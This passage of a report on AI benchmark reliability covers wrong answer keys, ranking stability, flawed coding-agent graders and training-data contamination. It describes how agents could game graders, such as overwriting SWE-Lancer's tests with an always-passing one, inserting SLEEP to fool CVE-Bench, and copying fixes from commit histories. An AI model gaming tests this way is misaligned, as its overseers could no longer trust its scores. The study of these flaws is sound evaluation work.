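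The medical audit in *From Small to Large* had a smaller effect. The auditing model flagged 136 questions, and a second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, re-examined them all and upheld 125 of the flags. The auditing model flagged none of 60 control questions, which all twelve models had answered correctly. Removing the 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points. The ranking changed only for DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had been tied; Flash moved 0.3 points ahead.

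Only 60 of the 125 questions, about 2% of the benchmark, could have favoured one model over another, because every model had missed the rest. Most of these 60 were ambiguous, and the auditor considered the key plainly wrong in only four. The audit skipped 1,076 questions that some of the twelve models passed and others failed, but on which the four leading models agreed, so it is better evidence about the leaders than about the rest. No clinician has reviewed the auditor's flags.

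### Hardt's case for rankings

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, thinks this pattern is general. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts most of the usual criticisms of benchmarks but points out that the field has made real progress by relying on them. He argues that this worked because rankings carry over from one dataset to another even though accuracies do not, which makes rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". On this view, researchers can still use a benchmark with many wrong labels for its main purpose, finding out which method is better.

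Some of the best evidence comes from the new ImageNet test set that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built from 10,000 fresh images. The accuracy of the model that had led on the old test fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and that of AlexNet, the 2012 network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Across all the models, the new accuracy was close to

new = 1.11 × old − 20.2%

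The slope is greater than 1, so the newer, more accurate models lost the least accuracy. Few models changed places, and AlexNet stayed in 64th. The former leader dropped to third and the fourth-placed model rose to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images.

Recht and colleagues recovered the original accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest of the images they had collected. Choosing different correctly labelled photographs was therefore enough to move a score by about ten points. A model that scores 83% on ImageNet would have scored differently on a slightly different selection of pictures.

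The images in that study came from the same website as the originals and showed the same classes. For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tried to make a dataset as different from ImageNet as they could. They chose 1,000 different classes and took 1,000 images for each from a huge collection scraped from the web, matching images to classes by their captions. Nobody checked the labels, so many more of them are wrong than in ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known network designs from scratch on the new data. They fixed in advance how much they would tune each design, to avoid steering the results towards the ranking they expected.

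The nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but their gains relative to AlexNet were nearly identical. On both datasets, the best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet. When Salaudeen and Hardt plotted each design's accuracy relative to AlexNet on one dataset against the other, the points lay close to a line with a slope of 1.01 (correlation 0.99).

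Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, asked whether careful labels are worth the money when the aim is to find the better of two models. They assumed that each item has two possible answers and that an annotator picks the correct one with probability greater than one half. A benchmark's builder who can afford a fixed number of labels could label many items once or, as is common practice, label a third as many items three times each and use the majority vote. Dorner and Hardt proved that a single label per item is better once the budget is large enough. They also tested nearly five billion combinations of settings with smaller budgets, and a single label was consistently better.

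If the better model's true lead is ε and each label in the key is right with probability q, its expected lead under that key is (2q − 1)ε. When annotators are right 75% of the time, half of the true lead remains. A majority vote of three annotators raises the key's accuracy to 84% and the remaining lead to 69% of its true size, an increase by a factor of 1.375. Using the same labels to cover three times as many items instead reduces random error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. The larger test therefore distinguishes the models better, even though a quarter of its key is wrong. With 1,500 labels of this accuracy, Dorner and Hardt can guarantee a 95% chance of identifying the best of more than 17 models, provided that the best model is right 85% of the time and the others 75%.

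### When rankings move

The theorem assumes that errors in the key don't favour the worse model. Only items on which two models disagree can affect which one scores higher. Suppose the better model alone is right on 6% of the items and the worse model alone is right on 4%, and that when the key is wrong on one of these items, it credits the other model. If the key is correct for 70% of the first group and 90% of the second, the better model gains a net 2.4 points from the first group and the worse model gains a net 3.2 points from the second. The worse model finishes 0.8 points ahead, and a larger test would only make this wrong ranking more certain.

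Dorner and Hardt point out that this could happen if the worse model had trained on part of the test set, and that extra labels can then be worth buying. In this example, a majority vote of five independent annotators would raise the key's accuracy to 84% in the first group and 99% in the second, just enough to rank the models correctly.

Dorner and Hardt also make an exception for benchmarks whose items are expensive to create or collect, even before labeling. Photographs cost almost nothing, so a builder can easily add more. Writing a new FrontierMath problem takes an expert mathematician a lot of work, so checking an existing answer may well be a better use of the money. Their proof covers only questions with two possible answers, and they describe extending it to more as an open problem.

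The nine image-model designs compared in ImageNot came from about a decade of research and covered a wider range of accuracy than language-model comparisons usually do, although a few pairs were almost level on ImageNet. When Salaudeen and Hardt repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset, the error bars of many of the best designs overlapped. Leading language models are often just as close. The four best models in *From Small to Large* have overlapping confidence intervals on all of its benchmarks, so the study treats them as a single tier. Small corrections can change the order of models this close, as they did on GSM8K.

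The nine designs also had the same training data, whereas companies train language models on different and mostly undisclosed text. Hardt considers this a serious threat to rankings, because a worse model may rank higher if it was trained more on the tested task. He proposes training every model on the same task-specific examples before comparing them. He also says that the stability of the ImageNet era does not extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking, where adding a few weak models can change the order at the top.

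Hardt's argument is therefore strongest when there is a single task, the models differ clearly in performance, and the errors are unrelated to any particular model. Developers advertise close comparisons between leading language models, where the argument is weakest.

### Claims that depend on the level

Many questions about a model concern its own abilities, not its rank, such as whether it can do a job unaided, how much of a field remains beyond it, or whether it is skilled enough to need new safeguards. A stable ranking doesn't help answer these questions. Salaudeen and Hardt warn against extending their result to benchmarks meant to give valid scores of a model's capabilities, and Dorner and Hardt make an exception for cases where a model's precise error rate matters more than its rank.

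Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* makes a claim about a level, the share of problems that models can solve. Epoch AI made the estimate before the audit by counting the problems that models had solved in at least one of many attempts. ChatGPT Agent had solved 49% in 16 attempts, and 32 attempts by GPT-5 had added only one problem that no other run had solved. Such a plateau could reflect a limit on the models' ability, but wrong answer keys also produce plateaus, because they cause correct answers to be marked wrong on every attempt. Some of the problems that seemed out of reach may have been among those that Epoch AI later corrected.

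Wrong answer keys can just as easily change comparisons between models and people. On PubMedQA, one of the benchmarks in *From Small to Large*, GPT-5.6 Luna and the human expert both scored 78.0%. Corrections that raised every model by two or three points across the four benchmarks could easily decide whether a model counts as better than an expert. The expert's score came from earlier work with the same kind of key, so it might rise too, but nobody can tell by how much without regrading the expert's answers.

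A danger threshold is a level that a developer has agreed to treat as a warning, for example by adding safeguards once a model scores above it on a test of some hazardous skill. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, though it is not such a test, show how revising the questions could change which models cross a threshold. If the threshold had been 40%, only Gemini 3 Pro would have crossed it on the original questions, but Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 would also have crossed it on the revised ones. The three models rank in the same order on both versions.

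The direction of the error also matters. The formula for observed accuracy can be rearranged as

A − a = r(f − a)

so a score is too low whenever a model does worse on the flawed items than on the sound ones. This is the usual case for capable models, because a wrong key penalises correct answers. On a test of dangerous knowledge, wrong keys will therefore tend to make a capable model look safer than it is. A model that has memorised the key has the opposite problem, since it gets credit on flawed items that it should have failed.

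A developer who knows roughly what fraction of the items are flawed, but not which ones or how the model did on them, can still put bounds on the model's accuracy on the sound items. If the score is A and the flawed fraction is r, that accuracy must lie between (A − r)/(1 − r) and A/(1 − r), because the credit rate on the flawed items must lie between 0 and 1. With 6% of the items flawed, a score of 47% could mean an accuracy anywhere from about 44% to 50%, before allowing for chance. If 42% were flawed, as in the original FrontierMath, a score of 40% could mean anything from 0% to 69%.

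## Do automatic graders accept correct work and reject incorrect work?

Automatic graders often reject correct work and accept incorrect work, even on benchmarks that experts have checked. A grader for multiple-choice questions only has to compare a letter with the answer key. Grading code is harder, because a bug usually has many correct fixes. The grader must pass all of them, including ones the benchmark's builders never thought of, and fail every patch that only appears to work.

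### How SWE-bench grades a code change

SWE-bench grades a patch with two sets of the project's own tests, both hidden from the model. The *fail-to-pass* tests fail on the original code and should pass once a patch fixes the bug. The *pass-to-pass* tests check that whatever worked before still works. The harness applies the model's patch, adds the test files from the human fix, and runs both sets. If any test fails, the patch gets no credit.

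Developers usually wrote the fail-to-pass tests to confirm that their own fix worked, so the tests can be too strict or too weak to judge other people's fixes.

### Task validity and outcome validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions that agent benchmarks should meet. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Impossible tasks and tasks with shortcuts violate this condition. *Outcome validity* means that the grader passes an agent if and only if the agent did the task.

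Zhu and colleagues turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which also covers how builders report results. When they applied it to ten popular benchmarks, they found flaws in task validity in seven, flaws in outcome validity in seven, and gaps in reporting in all ten.

In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from the customers of an airline or a shop. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to refuse them. The grader counts such a task as a success if the agent leaves the environment unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes. Zhu and colleagues found that a do-nothing agent would pass 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time, had scored 35%.

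It isn't obvious whether τ-bench violated task validity or outcome validity, and either label seems defensible. *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, uses the do-nothing agent as an example of poor task validity, since the agent passes without any knowledge of ticketing rules. But on the checklist's website, they give τ-bench 100 for task validity and 50 for outcome validity. The remedy is to make the grader check that the agent recognised the request as impossible.

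Other graders could also accept incorrect work. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive that agents could overwrite without the password. An agent could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. KernelBench, a benchmark of writing fast programs for graphics chips, compares each program's output with a reference program's on random inputs. The inputs varied in their values but not in their shape or memory layout, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that this overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

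An outdated grader can also make agents look worse than they are. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer use, including tasks on live websites. By the time of the assessment, changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section, which lowered one leading agent's score on that section by 28 points.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security holes in web applications. In one type of attack, the attacker sends a database a command to pause if a guess about its contents is true, then times the response. The grader only searched the database's log for the pause command, SLEEP, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never paused. This inflated scores by 32.5 points. In another type, the agent had to trick the application into contacting a forbidden server,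 but the grader also gave credit when the agent contacted the server directly. Zhu and colleagues report that the checklist reduced the benchmark's overestimation by 33 percentage points.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

The checklist's website gives SWE-bench Verified full marks for task validity. OpenAI created this version in 2024 to remove unfair tasks from the original. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* lists three problems with the original: overly specific tests, vague issue descriptions, and software environments that made tests fail regardless of the patch. OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 without major problems. Epoch AI later described the new version's error rate as relatively low.

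OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) was much less favourable. OpenAI gave its o3 model 64 attempts at every task and selected the 138 tasks that it did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of these, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks the tests were too narrow, requiring a particular way of writing the fix. In 26 they were too wide, checking for behaviour missing from the task description. The other seven had various problems.

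One narrow test concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. The issue is a request for the diagrams to show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden test file imports it by name, although the name does not appear in the issue. A model that solves the problem without a function of that name fails with an import error before the tests check its diagrams.

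One task with wide tests involves a function in the mathematics library SymPy that finds the roots of equations in modular arithmetic. The task describes only one bug, in which the function sometimes misses the root 0. The original pull request also fixed two other bugs, and its tests cover all three. OpenAI saw models fix the described bug and then fail the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with. Selecting tasks by failure, as in the screen Guo studied, picks out a disproportionate number of faulty ones, so the rate among the other 362 tasks is probably much lower. It is unlikely to be zero, though, so the whole benchmark probably has more than the 82 faulty tasks already found.

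Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, checked all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for tests that require more than the task description does. They gave two judge models each task's issue and tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task only if both models answered no. On tasks that people had already assessed, the judges caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Across the whole benchmark, 117 tasks (23%) were flagged. In one, a date-picker in the web framework Django crashes when someone enters a huge year. The issue only calls for stopping the crash, but the test passes only if the widget returns exactly "0-0-0".

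Aggarwal and Hu also ran the code, because a judge's opinion doesn't prove that a grader has rejected correct work. They took the 30 best submissions to the leaderboard and collected 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests on flagged tasks. They had a model loosen the test requirements that the issue didn't support, while checking that the unfixed code still failed and the human fix still passed. With the loosened tests, 61% of the patches passed.

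Loosening any test will let more patches through, including bad ones. To measure this effect, Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged. On those tasks, 29% of the failed patches then passed, compared with 61% on the flagged tasks. The difference supports the judges' flags, but some of the 61% must still be wrong. If all of those patches were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or about 7 to 12 percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu treat this as an upper limit.

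### Tests that accept incorrect fixes

The pass-to-pass tests can miss features that a patch breaks. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, point out that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human fix changed, so it can accept a patch that breaks a feature tested only in other files. They ran each project's complete tests on patches from three coding tools that SWE-bench had accepted, and 7.8% of those patches failed.

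Some incorrect patches pass even the complete tests. Wang and colleagues looked for them by having a language model write new tests on which the tool's patch and the human fix behaved differently. The model found such tests for 29.6% of the accepted patches. A patch that behaves differently can still be correct, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. Counting both problems, they estimate that about 11% of accepted patches are wrong and that the tools' scores were about six percentage points too high.

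One of the wrong patches also involves SymPy. When users created a point with automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy raised an error about imaginary coordinates even if the coordinates were ordinary numbers. The tool's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. This removed the false error, but it also made SymPy accept points that really did have imaginary coordinates, a case the hidden tests did not cover.

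*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) searched for such gaps more aggressively. It used a model to write subtly wrong patches that still passed the existing tests, and then to write new tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 previously accepted patches from the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. The leading submission's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it to fifth place.

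Some of these new tests had the opposite fault at first. Yu and colleagues found that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks were tied to details of the human fix, and corrected them. Some of the tests they kept are also debatable. One Django task is to change how a program passes a database password to another program. The human fix converts the password to text first. Yu and colleagues added a test with a password that isn't text, such as an integer, and 25 patches failed it. They count these patches as wrong because the other program accepts only text. But the request, as they summarise it, doesn't mention such passwords, so one of OpenAI's reviewers might have called this a wide test.

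There is no sharp line between an edge case that a competent developer should handle and a requirement that nobody stated. This may partly explain why Yu and colleagues rejected about twice the share of patches that Wang and colleagues did, since Wang and colleagues rejected only those they were certain about. The two studies also looked at different coding tools.

Like SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, has some weak tests. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, jonathanpgabor describes a task in which an agent must recover lost changes to a website and merge them into the main version. The tests check only the contents of the final files. The agent can read a folder that contains copies of those files, so it could pass by copying them without merging anything. The flaw remained even though the builders had spent an average of three hours of human review on each task.

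Overly strict tests lower scores and weak tests raise them, so the two errors partly cancel out. Stronger tests reduced the scores of the 30 submissions in *SWE-ABS* by an average of 14.6 points. Looser tests would have raised the scores of the 30 in Aggarwal and Hu's study by a median of at most 9 points. A typical score on SWE-bench Verified may therefore be more accurate than either figure alone suggests. The ranking of the leading submissions is less reliable. Stronger tests changed the rank of all 30 submissions in *SWE-ABS*, although the old and new rankings were fairly similar (correlation 0.82). Looser tests would have changed the rank of 28 of the 30 in Aggarwal and Hu's study.

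### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks have more detailed descriptions and typically require larger code changes. The recommendation lasted five months (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*).

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes an audit that led OpenAI to stop recommending a coding benchmark. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts at them. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways. In the first review, AI agents ran the tests and explored each project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review labelled 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five software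 engineers examined each task and labelled 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI put the overall figure at about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any broken tasks among them would raise both counts.

OpenAI sorted the problems into four groups: overly strict tests, underspecified prompts, misleading prompts and low-coverage tests. It had previously called the first two narrow tests and wide tests. OpenAI now attributes the second problem to the task description, which is often easier to repair than the tests. Misleading prompts point the model towards the wrong behaviour. Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers judged low coverage to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents judged it to be the main problem in 4.1%.

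Other reviewers also found many faults. Aggarwal and Hu's two judges flagged 258 of the 731 tasks (35%) for overly strict tests alone, though nobody has measured how often the judges wrongly flag sound tasks on this benchmark. The company Datacurve collected patches from ten model configurations for 30 randomly chosen tasks and used a judge model to assess whether each patch worked. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, SWE-Bench Pro's graders rejected 24% of the correct patches and accepted 8.5% of the incorrect ones.

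These two rates are enough to work out the effect on a score. If a model truly solves a share c of the tasks, and the grader rejects a share β of correct patches and accepts a share α of incorrect ones, the model's score is

A = (1 − β)c + α(1 − c)

With Datacurve's rates, a model that solves 80% of the tasks would score 62.5%, and one that solves 60% would score 49%. A true 20-point lead would shrink to 13.5 points. But thirty tasks is a small sample, and any mistakes by the judge model would be counted as mistakes by the graders.

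In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe repairing or removing 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks while preparing a new version for Scale AI. In 403 of these, the main fault could make a correct solution fail. Another 56 had a fault that made the task too easy or let incomplete work through, and the other 21 fitted neither description. The figure of 480 is a poor estimate of how many tasks had produced wrong verdicts, because 223 of the repairs changed only the grading files, often just to make the grader run fewer unrelated tests.

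Some of the grading faults were nevertheless real. In one task, every correct patch had to update an example settings file, which the hidden tests also modified. If the model's edit differed slightly from the expected one, the harness couldn't install the tests and recorded a failure. Two models lost a total of 44 runs to faults of this kind.

### How high could an honest score go?

If some tasks are impossible to pass honestly, even a perfect model will score below 100%. In the formula from the previous section, A = (1 − r)a + rf, a perfect model's accuracy on the sound tasks is a = 1. If it gets no credit on the flawed tasks, f = 0 and the highest possible score is 1 − r.

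At least 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (16.4%) are flawed, so a model that fails all the flawed tasks can score at most 83.6%. The best reported score at the time of OpenAI's audit was 80.9%. If that model had passed none of the flawed tasks, it would have solved almost 97% of the sound ones, and a later model that also failed the flawed tasks could have beaten it by at most 2.7 points.

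But GPT-5.2 solved 31 flawed tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. If the model with the best score had also passed 31 of the 82 flawed tasks, it would have solved only about 89% of the sound ones. A score below the ceiling may therefore still include passes on flawed tasks.

The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means passing about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound, so the model with the best score must have passed at least 75 broken ones. The table repeats this calculation with the agents' and engineers' counts of broken tasks.

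| Estimate | Broken tasks | Ceiling if no model can pass them | Fewest broken tasks passed at 80.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a researcher | 200 | 72.6% | 56 |
| OpenAI's overall estimate | about 219 | about 70% | about 75 |
| Software engineers | 249 | 65.9% | 105 |

These numbers are minimums because they assume the model solved every sound task. If it solved only 90% of them, it must have passed nearly 60% of the broken ones under the 30% estimate. Datacurve's figures are puzzling in a similar way. If the graders rejected 24% of every model's correct patches, a model that solved every task would score only 76%.

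Part of the explanation is that "broken" includes tasks with low-coverage tests, which are easier to pass than they should be and so don't lower the ceiling. Leaving them out raises the ceiling to about 75% on the engineers' count and 77% on the agents' count. The model scored 80.3%, so it must also have passed at least 36 tasks (engineers' count) or 26 tasks (agents' count) that the reviewers considered too strict, underspecified or misleading.

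A model can sometimes pass an unfair test by making the same choice as the original developer. This can happen when the hidden requirement follows a convention used elsewhere in the project or is the most natural option. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged a few tasks for requiring an exact error message or list order, but nearly all the leading submissions passed them. On average, the top 30 submissions solved 31% of all the flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 88% of the rest. A model that solved 31% of the 117 flagged tasks and all the others would score about 84%.

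The model may also have seen the human fix in training or found it during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Copying works particularly well on tasks with overly strict tests, since the original fix satisfies every unstated requirement.

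Finally, the reviewers may have been too strict. They had to decide whether someone could reasonably infer a missing requirement, and the engineers and agents disagreed about how many tasks failed that standard. OpenAI published its findings without labels for individual tasks, as Ganhotra points out, so outsiders can't check which of the disputed tasks the best model passed.

Aggarwal and Hu suggest an experiment that could distinguish good guesses from memorized answers. Researchers would prompt models for the unstated details, such as the exact string "0-0-0", first with the issue alone and then with access to the project's code. A model that needs the code has probably inferred the detail from the project's conventions. If a model produces an arbitrary string from the issue alone, it has more likely been trained on the fix, especially if models released before the fix became public cannot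 do the same.

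## Has the model already seen the answers, or can it look them up?

A model can get a benchmark's answers in two ways. *Contamination* happens when the training data includes benchmark items or their answers. *Retrieval* happens when an agent uses its tools to find a known answer during the test. These problems need different remedies, because an agent can still look up answers that were removed from its training data, and a model trained on the answers may still reproduce them without network access.

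### Reciting the answers

The most direct evidence of contamination is a model that can recite the answers. For its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, tests and human-written fix. It had up to 15 turns to elicit information about the task from the other model and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained and graded the contamination from "none" to "strong". Because GPT-5 had the fix and might have leaked it, another judge checked the "strong" cases for hints that revealed too much.

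All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Given only the ID of a Django task, Gemini described the bug and wrote out the corrected rule for valid usernames. This is strong evidence that Gemini had already seen the task, since the ID contains no information about the bug.

The other two published examples are less clear. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix after GPT-5 told it that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. That hint nearly reveals the fix, although GPT-5.2 also included a check for a missing password, which wasn't in the hint. Claude quoted word for word a comment from the astronomy library Astropy. The human fix deleted that comment, so it must have been in Astropy's public code beforehand, and Claude could have learned it without seeing the fix.

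OpenAI published examples of tasks that the models could recall, but not how many each model could recall. Even that number would have understated contamination, because a model may remember too little of a fix to recite it but enough to help it write one.

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) tested for this kind of partial knowledge by asking models to name the file containing a bug from the issue text alone. The best accuracy was 76% on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on projects outside SWE-bench. Contamination could explain the gap, but models may instead know the layout of SWE-bench's projects better because those projects are popular.

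### New questions and later questions

Another approach is to write new items that closely resemble the old ones and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write 1,205 new problems without help from language models, and matched them to the originals by the number of steps and the size of the answers. The match seems to have been good. People asked to pick out one new problem from among four old ones succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems, compared with 4.1 old ones.

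Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, while the leading models did about equally well on both sets. Models with larger drops also tended to assign a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, which suggests they had partly memorised it.

Unlike recitation, this comparison estimates how much a score is inflated, but its accuracy depends on how closely the two sets match. For example, the drop in scores on Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet photographs probably came from an imperfect match rather than memorisation.

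The absence of a drop in score on new problems doesn't show that a model is uncontaminated, either, because it may have seen the old problems and still be able to solve the new ones. Zhang and colleagues think this is the more likely explanation for the leading models. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of a drop, and the company is unlikely to have kept the test out of only that model's training data.

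Comparing a model's scores on existing questions by date takes less work than writing new questions. If the model does worse on questions published after its training data ends, it may have seen the earlier ones. But the wording of the questions can hide this drop. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 questions based on mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period. The eight models tested scored an average of 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after their training cutoffs.

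The result changed when the questions were fill-in-the-blank sentences from the papers' abstracts. Accuracy was 0.7 to 5.3 points lower after the cutoff in all six comparisons scored by a judge model. Rewriting the programming problems in another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, also removed a drop that earlier researchers had found. A model can therefore have trained on the source of a question without a drop in accuracy at the cutoff. A drop can also have causes other than training on the source, such as later questions being harder.

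### Marker strings and statistical tests

Benchmark builders can help developers keep test data out of training by putting a *canary string*, a unique sequence of characters, in every file of a benchmark. Developers can then find those files and remove them from their training data. According to the LessWrong post *Reasons to care about canary strings*, the practice began in 2022 with BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. Several models have since reproduced the BIG-bench string, including GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Google searches its training data for the text of benchmark questions instead of for canary strings. This can catch a copied question that has lost its string, but it may miss other material about the benchmark that still contains one.

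A model that reproduces a canary string has trained on text that contained it, but that text could be a blog post about the benchmark rather than the test itself. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by agents, puts the same string in its public files and on its private items, so a model that reproduces it may have seen either. Failure to reproduce the string doesn't show that the items are new to the model, because it may have trained on copies without the string.

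Statistical tests check for subtler signs that a model was trained on a benchmark, such as the model assigning higher probability to the benchmark's text than to similar text it wasn't trained on. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tried three such methods on 25 models and found that they gave the right result in only 201 of 335 cases. One method gave false positives when the comparison text differed from the benchmark in ways unrelated to the model's training. Another needed far more text than a typical benchmark contains.

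A negative result may therefore only mean that the test was too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, estimate the smallest share of contaminated items that a test could reliably detect as

α = 2.486 / (e√m)

In this formula, m is the number of items tested, and e measures how well the test separates seen items from unseen ones. It is the difference between their average scores divided by the standard deviation of the unseen items' scores. The constant corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting real contamination. With 500 items and an e of 0.5, α is about 22%, so if a developer had trained on 50 of the 500 items, the test would probably miss it. The formula is approximate, and Shihab and colleagues found it unreliable for planning small audits.

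Searching the training data is more reliable, but few developers publish theirs. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the open training data for Olmo 3, a model whose developers had tried to remove benchmark items. They found exact copies of about half the logic puzzles in the ZebraLogic benchmark. For 78% of the problems in CodeForces, a programming benchmark, they found text with equivalent content, often in different words. Common filters check for shared runs of words, so they miss such rewordings.

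### How much does contamination raise a score?

Finding a benchmark in the training data doesn't show how much its presence there raised the score. Olmo 3's accuracy on ZebraLogic rose from 18% to 28.4% during a training stage in which Spiesberger and colleagues found no copies of the puzzles. It then rose to 32.9% during a stage that did include copies. The researchers attribute the second increase to training on the puzzles, but it was only 4.5 points with about half the benchmark in the data.

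Researchers can measure the effect of contamination by controlling what a model sees in training. For *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Up to ten copies barely changed the scores, while around 100 copies raised them sharply. The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

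Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, found a more general effect. Each task had four options and depended on an invented fact that a model could not work out. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on half the facts, so for every task one version had seen the fact and the other had not. Versions that had not seen the fact scored about 25%, the level of guessing. Seeing it raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the type of task, and some of the gain remained when Singh reworded the tasks. This may differ from the MATH result because Singh's models only had to remember one fact, whereas the models tested on MATH had to reproduce a whole solution. The results don't give evaluators a standard amount to subtract from a contaminated score.

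Training on test items can also help a model with other items of the same kind. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark, its score on the other half also improved, sometimes by as much as on the half used for training. Its scores on related benchmarks usually didn't improve. Comparing a model's scores on the original questions and on new, closely matched ones may not reveal this narrow kind of learning, because the model would do well on the new ones too.

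The effect of contamination also depends on how likely the model was to succeed without it. Suppose a model remembers the answers to a share s of the tasks. If it would have solved those tasks with probability p, and memory raises this to q, its score rises by

s(q − p)

A strong model can gain little on a clear, fair task, because p is already high, and much more on a task with unstated requirements, where p is low but the original fix still passes.

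OpenAI first suspected contamination because GPT-5.2 solved 31 almost impossible tasks. In one of them, the tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had introduced a parameter of that name around version 4.1. This information probably came from Django's public release notes or documentation, which a developer might reasonably want the model to have learned. It is still an unfair advantage on this test, because it reveals what the hidden tests check.

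As a rough illustration, suppose a model remembers the fixes to 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, spread evenly over the 82 tasks known to be flawed and the other 418. Suppose also that it always solves the tasks whose fixes it remembers, and that without memory it would solve none of the flawed tasks and 90% of the others. Memory would then let it solve about 8 more of the flawed tasks and 4 more of the others, raising its score by only about 2.5 percentage points.

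GPT-5.2's 31 surprising successes account for 6.2 points on the 500-task benchmark. Some may have been good guesses, and memory may have helped on other tasks too, so the effect of contamination could be smaller or larger than 6.2 points. OpenAI concluded that progress on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. The recitations make this plausible, but they don't show how much of any model's score, or of the progress between models, came from memory.

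### Finding the answer during the test

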